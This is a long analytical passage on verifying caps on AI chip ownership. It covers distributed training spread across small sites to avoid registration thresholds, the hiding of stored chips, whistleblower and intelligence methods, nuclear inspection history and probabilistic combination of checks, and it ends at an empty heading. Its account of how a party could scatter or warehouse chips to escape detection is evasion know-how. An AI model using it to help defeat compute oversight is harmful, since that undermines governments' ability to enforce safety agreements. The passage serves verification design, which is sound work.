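Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes. Ordinary internet connections are fast enough for this.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a developer that keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a 16-H100 site uses about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, so satellites would not detect it.

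The table shows the cheapest arrangements he found for training runs of up to two years. The fourth column is a rough calculation from his figures, assuming each run takes the full two years.

| Training run | Sites | H100-equivalents | Needed in one building | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | 20 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | 200 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,000 | 2,000 | $3.8 billion |

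Spreading out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes almost three times as many chips, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the work. Rahman also finds that it costs about three times as much, but he doesn't consider this a serious barrier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes nearly 40 times as many chips, because the slow connections become a much bigger problem.

The violator also gets a worse model for its money. Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model and wastes much of the extra training. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster with a better choice of model size. His cost figures are therefore for crossing a legal limit, and matching a competitor's model would cost more.

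The results for small runs are more reliable than those for large ones. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of 10²⁵ and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman bases the main efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. He also assumes that the violator has enough good training data and stays undetected for up to two years. But the methods are improving, and he usually makes pessimistic assumptions about performance at larger scales.

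A party that wanted only to avoid satellites wouldn't need sites as small as 16 chips. It could split 100,000 H100-equivalents across 100 sites of 1,000, each using about 1 megawatt by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Rahman finds that the penalty for splitting up chips is much smaller when sites are larger. Sites of this size are probably the more serious threat to a cap on ownership, since they are too small for satellites to identify reliably but large enough to be useful.

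Having many sites gives the verifier more chances to find one. If it has an independent 1 percent chance of finding each of the 100 sites, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But that site would contain only 1,000 of the 100,000 chips. Finding it would prove that the party had lied without showing by how much, unless documents or equipment there led inspectors to the other sites. Rahman suggests coordinating inspections across the suspected network, partly because some newer training methods can continue after losing a site.

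He sees little hope in monitoring internet traffic, because a violator can easily disguise it, and thinks limits on internet speed would burden everyone else far too much. He prefers chip registers with location verification, challenge inspections and whistleblower programs. He would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this rule, 50 older chips such as A100s could stay below a computing-power limit of 16 H100s while holding a much larger model, because they have a lot of memory for their speed. The memory rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about half.

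Rahman assumes that the largest data centers can't be hidden, because they use too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure, as are Teague and colleagues. If Rahman is right, scattered sites are the main concern, but otherwise a violator may not need to accept the drawbacks of scattering its chips.

### Chips that aren't running

Even a perfect search for working data centers would not find chips in storage. The undeclared stock has three parts:

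*undeclared stock* = chips running at large sites + chips running at small sites + stored chips

Satellites, infrared images and power records can help limit the first term. They do little about the second and nothing about the third.

Suppose the verifier initially estimates a 20 percent chance that the party has 100,000 undeclared chips, and considers them equally likely to be running in one large data center or sitting in a warehouse. It then searches with a 90 percent chance of finding the data center, and finds nothing. It should lower its estimate to about 12 percent, and almost all of the remaining risk is from stored chips. If it forgot about the warehouse, it would lower its estimate to about 2 percent.

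An ordinary warehouse could hold 100,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that is 12,500 servers. If each server's crate took up one square meter and workers stacked the crates three high, they would cover about 4,200 square meters, plus aisles. The Federation of American Scientists report advises analysts that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse rather than a data center. This advice helps analysts find working chips, but a verifier who relied on it would dismiss a warehouse where a party was storing chips.

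The party would need about 140 megawatts of power and cooling to run 100,000 stored H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A verifier could therefore look for data centers with a lot of unused capacity, and for new ones whose owners haven't said which chips they will hold. This could limit how many stored chips the party could start using before anyone noticed, though it wouldn't show how many were in storage.

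## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Satellites and power meters can detect almost nothing from a warehouse of unplugged chips. But the people who bought, paid for, delivered or guard the chips could tell the verifier about them. If the party later puts the chips to work, it will also need builders, technicians and researchers, who could do the same.

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about undeclared computing power. The table adds what each might know and whether a party would still need them if it stored its chips without using them.

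| Who | What they might know | Needed for stored chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and executives who order the violation | The plan and the true total | Yes |
| Purchasing, finance and legal staff | Sellers, payments, delivery addresses | Yes |
| Suppliers' staff | What they shipped, and where | Yes |
| Construction workers and cluster designers | The site's power, cooling and layout | No |
| Maintenance and security staff | That the building contains chips | A few |
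| AI researchers and engineers | The computing jobs that run there | No |
| Specialists who defeat other checks | How the party fooled trackers or inspectors | Perhaps |

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from these people. Whistleblower programs invite staff to report violations. In interviews, staff may reveal a violation unintentionally. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the party's cooperation. Baker and colleagues call each method a "layer" of verification, meaning that a full version could in principle confirm compliance without the others.

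People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. A party that wanted to extract the secret keys from its chips, for example, would need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifier could plausibly identify most of the leading specialists and offer each a private way to report.

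### How a whistleblower program could work

Staff can leak information without a formal program, but under a formal program the inspected party agrees to let its staff talk, which makes several safeguards possible.

The parties would first agree on a narrow subject for reports and interviews. Under an ownership cap, staff could report chips missing from the declaration, but could not hand over models, code or data. The parties could also agree on the questions the verifier may ask. If the verifier pressed staff for trade secrets, the party would then hear about it from its own employees.

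Staff also need to know what their employer has declared. A technician knows which building she works in, but not whether it is on the register. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their work on a computer that both sides supervise. A representative of each side stays in the room but cannot see the screen. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, to check that staff see the same declaration it received. For a chip register, an employee might only have to search for her building's address.

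Private contact is harder to arrange. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose government has put a camera above her keyboard or tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore favor visits to a building that the verifier controls, perhaps an office near the workplace. The party would have to send relevant staff regularly, so that a visit by itself would arouse no suspicion, and every visit would last the same length of time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also recommends regular in-person meetings, in case a government blocks other ways of reporting.

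Such visits need few interviewers if the group is small. Two half-hour visits a year for 2,000 people take 2,000 hours, about one interviewer's working year. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so covering everyone at one of them would take about 50 interviewers.

A bigger problem is that the party decides whom to send, and it won't send guards from an undeclared warehouse. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the staff list with publications, social media and the usual size of such teams, and they point out that any impostors could report the deception. The comparison should work fairly well for AI researchers, who are few and often publish, but much less well for truck drivers and electricians. The verifier could do better by choosing interviewees itself, for instance from suppliers' payrolls.

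Whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk. Proposals include money, anonymity and asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) would extend asylum to a whistleblower's family. Rewards could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that someone else can confirm. Scher and colleagues hope that people working on secret AI projects will report those projects because they fear what they are building. A researcher training a banned model may feel that fear, but a purchasing clerk who thinks the chips protect her country has much less reason to. An ownership cap would therefore probably have to rely more on money and protection.

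Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. Their rating covers how quickly governments could set one up, not how many people would use it.

### Interviews

Interviews can be useful even when the interviewees don't want to reveal anything. If a hundred engineers have to describe their work over the past year, any who are hiding a project must invent months of other activity and keep their stories consistent. Under an ownership cap, the verifier could ask logistics staff from different companies about the same deliveries and compare the addresses they give.

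The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they inspect. Scher suggests that an official from the interviewee's country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, whereas Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral places with guarantees of safety. The two aims conflict, since few people will accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

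In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. At first the scientists refused to speak without an Iraqi official in the room. Many outsiders took this as proof of a hidden arsenal, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. A refusal to speak in private may show only that the interviewee is afraid.

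Lie detectors wouldn't settle whether interviewees are telling the truth. The CIA requires polygraph tests for its staff, but the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the science didn't support using them to screen employees. In its example of 10,000 employees including ten spies, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Scher thinks even a weak signal could usefully prompt further investigation, and recommends research into better methods. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger, but don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

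### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can recruit an official (human intelligence), intercept calls and messages (signals intelligence) or break into a purchasing department's computers (cyber intelligence). These methods work on stored chips as well as running ones, because buying either leaves records of orders and payments.

Buying a large stock of chips should leave a long financial trail. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion. Banks in many countries must report suspicious payments, and Wasil and colleagues describe how one such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A government could reduce the risk of detection by paying through shell companies or its own banks. It could also buy from a domestic chipmaker, so that no money would cross a border.

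According to Scher, agencies could watch organizations already under suspicion for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. To find unknown ones, they could run sting operations, posing as a secret project to see which chip owners offer to sell. Scher warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because it needs relatively few chips. A stock of 100,000 chips should be much easier to detect than the small experiments he has in mind.

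Baker and colleagues expect national intelligence agencies to do this work, because these agencies have decades of experience and governments would not want an international body spying on them. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on rival powers to watch each other. Brazil, for example, might trust the United States to catch China cheating and China to catch the United States. But Brazil could not check their accusations, because an agency that publishes its evidence may reveal its source. Arms control treaties such as New START forbid interference with "national technical means", which in practice are mainly satellites. These treaties do not protect spies in the same way, so a party could imprison an informant without breaking the treaty.

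The Megaspeed case shows that an agency can learn a lot about the people involved without finding the hardware. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Even if the officials are right, their conclusion does not reveal where the company's roughly 50,000 uncatalogued chips are.

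### How likely is it that someone talks?

AI projects involve a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out data center builders and suppliers.

Suppose *n* people know about a hidden stock, and each has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

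*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 200 insiders and a 1 percent chance each, *P* is about 87 percent. With 30 insiders, perhaps enough to buy and guard a warehouse of chips, it is 26 percent. The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows:

| Insiders | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

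An insider also has to know that something is wrong. If only 50 of the 200 know the site is undeclared, the chance of a report falls from 87 percent to about 40 percent. This is the main reason to let staff see the declaration.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that staff decide independently whether to talk. A government that hides chips picks its 200 staff for loyalty, watches them all and threatens them all with the same punishment, so whatever keeps one of them quiet tends to keep the others quiet too.

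Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that security at the hidden site is lax, in which case each of the 200 insiders has a 2 percent chance of reporting. Otherwise security is so tight that nobody will report. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 87 to 49 percent. Adding more insiders cannot raise this chance above 50 percent.

Silence is therefore much weaker evidence than the simple formula implies. Take a verifier that initially sees a 20 percent chance of a hidden stock and then hears nothing:

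| | After one silent year | After two silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent insiders | 3% | 0.4% |
| 200 insiders, half a chance of tight security | 11% | 11% |

Each year without a report from an insider is reassuring if insiders act independently of one another, but if they don't, almost all the reassurance comes in the first year, because any hidden stock that goes unreported that long almost certainly has tight security. A verifier could reduce this problem by seeking out people the party didn't select, such as a foreign supplier's staff or former employees living abroad.

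### Iraq, Biopreparat and Natanz

Three weapons programs that human sources helped expose give some idea of how long a government can keep a secret.

Iraq revived its biological weapons program around 1985. After the 1991 Gulf War, it told UN inspectors it had done only a little defensive research. The inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, that year, and Iraq said the plant made animal feed. Their breakthrough came when they learned from records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In April 1995 the inspectors reported a high risk that Iraq had used some of it for weapons. On July 1 Iraq admitted to making anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons.

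Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in early August. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Iraq had already confessed to half of the program because of the missing growth medium, though Kamel often gets the credit for exposing it. His defection brought out the other half, mostly because Iraq feared what he would say.

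Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organization founded in the early 1970s, secretly developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. The treaty banning such weapons did not provide for inspectors. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation that people had eaten tainted meat. The West got its first detailed inside account in 1989, about 16 years after Biopreparat began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied having a weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

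If Biopreparat had an average of 15,000 staff over those 16 years, its one defector corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 240,000 per person per year. At that rate, the chance of a report from a group of 200 insiders in any given year is less than 0.1 percent. This comparison is pessimistic, because few Soviet scientists could travel, many knew only their own part of the work, and nobody offered them a safe way to report. There may also have been other informants who remain secret. Even so, a 1 percent chance per person looks optimistic for a closed state that takes security seriously.

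Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group described it at a press conference in Washington. Construction had begun about two years earlier, but the IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years. Until then the agency had checked the sites and material Iran declared and reported no diversion. Iran argued that it didn't yet have to declare Natanz, because its agreement required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It is still disputed whether the exiles had their own source or got the information from an intelligence agency. Their account was incomplete, and independent analysts used satellite pictures to identify the site as a centrifuge plant.

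All three programs stayed at least partly hidden for ten years or more, and these are only the ones we know about. Such delays would be far too long for a chip agreement, because a banned training run may take only a few months. An informant who came forward after ten years would be describing old chips and a run that had ended long before.

Human sources can also be wrong. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, said Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim in his speech to the UN in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The United States had given his story more weight than Kamel's 1995 statement to inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true. An agreement that offers money and asylum will attract some people like Curveball, which is another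 reason to pay only for claims that inspectors can confirm.

### Laws and rewards in 2026

The United States has the most experience with paying informants. Its financial regulator, the SEC, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Wasil and colleagues note that three people shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. That was a fifth of the $415 million the bank paid to settle the case in 2016.

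Chip smuggling has no whistleblower reward program of its own yet. The closest is run by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, which rewards tips about sanctions violations and money laundering. It accepts tips from people abroad, who can remain anonymous by reporting through a lawyer but must identify themselves before receiving a reward, according to Latham & Watkins. A proposed rule would also let FinCEN pass tips to BIS, the export control agency (Mayer Brown, 2026). But many export cases now fall under a 2018 law that FinCEN's program doesn't clearly cover, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That article comes from a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would benefit from a new program, but its point about the gap seems sound.

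The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would fill the gap with a program at BIS. The Senate's approval was announced on May 22, 2026, in Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives the main terms:

- BIS sets up a secure reporting platform within 120 days.
- Informants receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects.
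- A credible report leads to a formal investigation within 60 days, with updates to the informant every 30 days.
- Employers may not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully report a violation.

The bill was still waiting for a House vote in June. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, but Eastland doesn't list this one among them. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

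The possible rewards are large. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports that BIS collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025, and mentions a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. If a tip had led to a fine of that size, the informant could have received $25 million to $76 million.

A treaty could not simply copy this model, because a government that hides chips won't pay a fine to the verifier, so the parties would need to set up a reward fund in advance. In the running example, $25 million would be about 1 percent of the cost of the 100,000 hidden H100s. The fund should also pay quickly, since rewards based on fines can take years to arrive. The Justice Department started a program in October 2026 that pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as prosecutors bring charges, according to Legal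 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026). The program covers only fraud in health care and federal benefits, but a chip fund could pay as soon as inspectors found the chips.

AI employees have less protection than informants in finance. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against current and former staff and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal AI law or serious dangers, but it offers no rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November, after its sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in September. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

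The European Union protects whistleblowers but doesn't require that they be rewarded. A 2019 directive bans retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal channel for reports. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. But the act regulates AI systems and models, so simply owning undeclared chips would not violate it. European countries would have to write a chip agreement into law before the protection covered people who reported undeclared chips.

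In China, a person who told foreign inspectors about hidden chips could be in serious danger. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, covers giving foreign organizations documents or data related to national security. Under rules from 2022, the state security authorities pay citizens for tips about spying, with 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable, so a colleague could earn a reward by turning in the whistleblower. China also rewards people who report some violations to its own regulators, but no published Chinese rule appears to protect someone who reports to a foreign verifier. An agreement would have to require a specific exemption for such reports, and Chinese staff would have to believe that their government would respect it.

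### When AI does more of the work

AI developers are trying to automate much of their own research. If they succeed, a secret project will need fewer people, so the verifier will have fewer potential informants. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. He also notes that these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

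Baker and colleagues reply that people would still have to lead the organization, build and maintain the data centers, and oversee what the AI systems do. Their reply is more convincing for an ownership cap than for a ban on certain research. Suppose a hidden data center has 200 insiders, 60 of them researchers and engineers, and AI replaces 50 of those 60. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls from 87 to 78 percent. For a warehouse with 30 insiders and no researchers, the chance stays the same. It would fall further in both cases if AI also took over purchasing and accounting, whose staff know about stored chips as well as running ones.

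Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A party could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it. If the job took five people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is about 5 percent.

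## Judging the evidence together

These checks give the verifier several partial results: a balance from sales records, counts from declared sites, replies from registered chips, findings from a search for hidden buildings, and any reports from informants. The verifier must combine them into one judgment about the party's stock. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar task twice in the early 1990s, when South Africa and North Korea each submitted a first full declaration of their nuclear material. In South Africa, the inspectors gradually concluded that the declaration was complete. In North Korea, they found within months that the declaration was wrong, but could not establish by how much.

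### South Africa's fifteen years of records

South Africa accepted full inspections in September 1991, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. A pilot plant there had been making highly enriched uranium since the 1970s, so the inspectors had to work out how much it could have produced and compare that with what South Africa showed them.

The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The records included the plant's electricity use from 1980 onward. The inspectors calculated a balance for uranium-235, compared the operating logs with the power data and took samples of the uranium.

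The inspectors also checked that the records were genuine. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, inspectors describe reconstructing the plant's history with hand calculators. Forensic experts from several countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and all reached the same result. South Africa promised in writing to give the inspectors access "anytime, anyplace".

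The uranium accounts still didn't quite balance. The plant had never measured its depleted uranium properly because the material was worth so little. South Africa also withheld shipping documents that would have identified its foreign suppliers. In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the inspections began. It had completed six and made the uranium core for a seventh. The inspectors had visited the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, and reported no evidence of testing there. South Africa had abandoned the site without testing a weapon, so their report was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of what the site was for.

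South Africa's declared inventory included the uranium from its bombs, so the declaration could be complete even though the government had hidden the material's history. A complete declaration would be enough for an ownership cap, which doesn't depend on past use. The inspectors might have discovered the weapons program anyway. Their team leader recalled that South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for.

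By September 1993, the inspectors had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They had examined thousands of records and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The agency now said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output matched the declaration, which is a stronger claim than saying it had found no evidence against the declaration. The balance at a second plant was still unresolved.

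South Africa first received the IAEA's broadest assurance, that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use, in the agency's statement for 2010. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA gave this assurance only to countries that had also accepted an additional agreement, which South Africa did in 2002. The 19-year wait therefore had a partly legal cause. But even with a helpful government and unusually good records, it took two years to reach a fairly confident answer about one plant.

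### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors tested this claim by wiping the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium-241. It builds up as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of remaining plutonium-241 atoms, the years since purification are approximately

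*t* = ln(1 + *R*) / 0.0485

A ratio of 5 percent means about one year, 10 percent about two and 16 percent about three. The samples indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the declared plutonium, although both should have come from the same fuel. North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the boxes.

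These measurements showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. The amount was at most a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms, enough for a bomb, if it came from the larger reactor.

Samples from two suspected waste sites might have settled the question. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-story building. Satellite photographs showed that it once had two stories, before someone piled earth around the lower one. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the basement, saying the building was military. On April 1, 1993, 11 months after the declaration, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

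The inspectors then lost another source of evidence. In 1994 they wanted to measure fuel rods from particular positions in the reactor to learn whether its first load of fuel was still inside. North Korea unloaded the rods quickly and didn't let the inspectors select any, so they could no longer use the rods to find out.

### Whether chips leave a trace

Chips leave no such residue where they ran. Empty racks show how many servers could have fit, but not how many were there or when they were removed.

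Factories are more promising. A chip plant uses blank wafers, chemicals and electricity roughly in proportion to its output, and its machines log the wafers they process. These records could help check declared chip production, as power data helped check South Africa's uranium production. A party could falsify them, but it would have to make years of entries agree across many machines and suppliers. Computer files can't be dated by their ink, so the verifier would want copies of the logs before anyone had a reason to change them.

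Serial numbers may offer another trace. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 their method gave 327 tanks, against 342 in German records found after the war. Conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,550. If a maker numbers its products consecutively from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of *k* items is *m*, a good estimate of total production is

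*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Suppose a chipmaker says it has made 1,050,000 chips, but the highest serial number among 300 randomly chosen chips is 1,150,000. The estimated total is about 1,154,000, so the maker has roughly 104,000 chips to explain.

A maker that expects this test can number its chips randomly or give the hidden ones a separate series. The method would therefore work best on chips made before anyone was thinking about a treaty, which are also the ones with the poorest sales records. But it estimates how many chips a company made, not who has them now.

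### How partial checks combine

Suppose that, before checking, the verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a party has 100,000 undeclared chips and an 80 percent chance that it has none. It runs three checks, which would have a 50, 40 and 60 percent chance of missing the chips, and all three find nothing. Assume for now that the checks never raise a false alarm.

If *q* is the initial probability of a hidden stock and *m* the probability that all three checks miss it, the probability after a clean result is

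*P* = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

If the misses are independent, *m* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and *P* falls to about 3 percent. If the misses fully overlap, any stock that escapes the best check also escapes the other two, so they add nothing. Then *m* is 0.4, and *P* falls only to about 9 percent.

Methods that look for the same thing are likely to overlap. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power use. Neither would detect a warehouse of unplugged chips. Five protect whistleblowers, who could reveal such a warehouse, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence, which might find the purchase records. A verifier that already has good satellite images would probably gain more from a supplier's accounts than from another way of detecting heat.

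Checks can also miss less together than they would if they were independent, provided each one catches what the others miss. With the miss probabilities above, every hidden stock could in principle be caught by at least one of the three.

The verdict also depends on what the verifier believed at the start:

| Initial probability of a hidden stock | After three clean checks, independent misses | After three clean checks, fully overlapping misses |
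|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 20% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |

Two governments could therefore agree about every inspection and still disagree about whether the party was complying. A government that initially saw a 5 percent chance of hidden chips would be satisfied even if chips missed by one inspection would be missed by all the others. A government that started at 50 percent would still have doubts even if the inspections' chances of missing chips were independent.

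### From a probability to an upper bound

A hidden stock could be any size, and larger ones are generally easier to find. To state an upper bound, the verifier has to consider several sizes. The figures in this table are invented to show the method:

| Undeclared chips | Initial probability | Chance that every check misses them | Probability after clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | not applicable | 92.6% |
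| 50,000 | 8% | 0.5 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 0.3 | 2.1% |
| 300,000 | 6% | 0.1 | 0.7% |

To get the last column, the verifier multiplies each initial probability by the chance of a miss, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. Before the checks, the verifier could be 95 percent confident only that the party had no more than 300,000 undeclared chips. The checks lower that limit to 50,000. If the party declared 1,000,000 chips, the upper bound on its total stock is 1,050,000, at the same level of confidence.

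That verdict is more useful than "no evidence of undeclared chips" because readers can compare the number with the cap and ask where the probabilities came from, although the verifier would have trouble answering that question.

### Why nobody knows the miss probabilities

Researchers cannot measure how often a check misses hidden chips, because they have no set of hidden stocks whose size and location they already know. Prosecuted smuggling cases are a poor substitute because they leave out the smugglers who were never caught.

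Tests on cooperative sites can't fill the gap either. Ansari reports that programs have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. No published study gives a false alarm rate for one of the simpler methods, detecting training from power use.

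The verifier also needs to know how likely the method is to miss chips hidden where a party that knew the method would put them. This probability will usually be much higher than the average across all hiding places.

### What has been tested

The table compares the main methods by the best evidence for each.

| Method | What it helps to bound | What has been tested | Scale | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
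| Production and sales records | Chips a party has received | Epoch AI's estimate, compared with Nvidia's figures | About 7 million chips | Nobody known to be hiding sales |
| Tracing sold chips | Chips on makers' lists | Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites | About 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips | A company under investigation, which denies wrongdoing |
| Site inspections | Chips in declared buildings | Company audits and export inspections | Thousands of fake servers in the Super Micro case | Alleged smugglers |
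| Remote identity and location checks | Registered chips that reply | A basic location check for the H100, and chip fingerprints | 24 chips in the main fingerprint test | Nobody trying to cheat |
| Satellite search | Large working data centers | A program that recognizes known sites | Found all the large sites in its sample and missed all four small ones | Nobody known to be hiding a site |
| Human sources and intelligence | Running and stored chips | Past weapons programs | Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran | Governments that hid programs for ten years or more |

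Sales records gave the most precise result, but in a case where the company had no known reason to mislead anyone. Only human sources and intelligence have a track record against determined governments, and they were slow. Site inspections are the most familiar method, but the Super Micro case suggests that even ordinary smugglers will try to fool inspectors.

### What researchers conclude

Baker and colleagues are optimistic in the long run because they see plausible ways around every technical obstacle they identified. But they think that until research makes substantial progress, a party could probably defeat the technical layers (features built into chips and monitoring devices attached to chips).

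Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more optimistic. They say they have found "workable approaches" even under pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss. They rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This would include installing special monitoring hardware in data centers and building a data center that both sides had checked and could trust. They don't expect certainty, and cite US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified about a missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

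Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use, while meters built into chips still need research. Ansari thinks the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals are, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic.

An ownership cap avoids some of these problems, because counting chips doesn't require a meter on each one or proof of how a developer trained a model. But the five years of work that Harack and colleagues have in mind would help a cap much less, because most of it would improve oversight of chips the verifier already knows about. A monitoring device in a declared data center can't detect chips in an undeclared warehouse. For a cap, the money would be better spent on preserving old sales records, registering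 new chips and measuring how well searches work.

### What a trial would need

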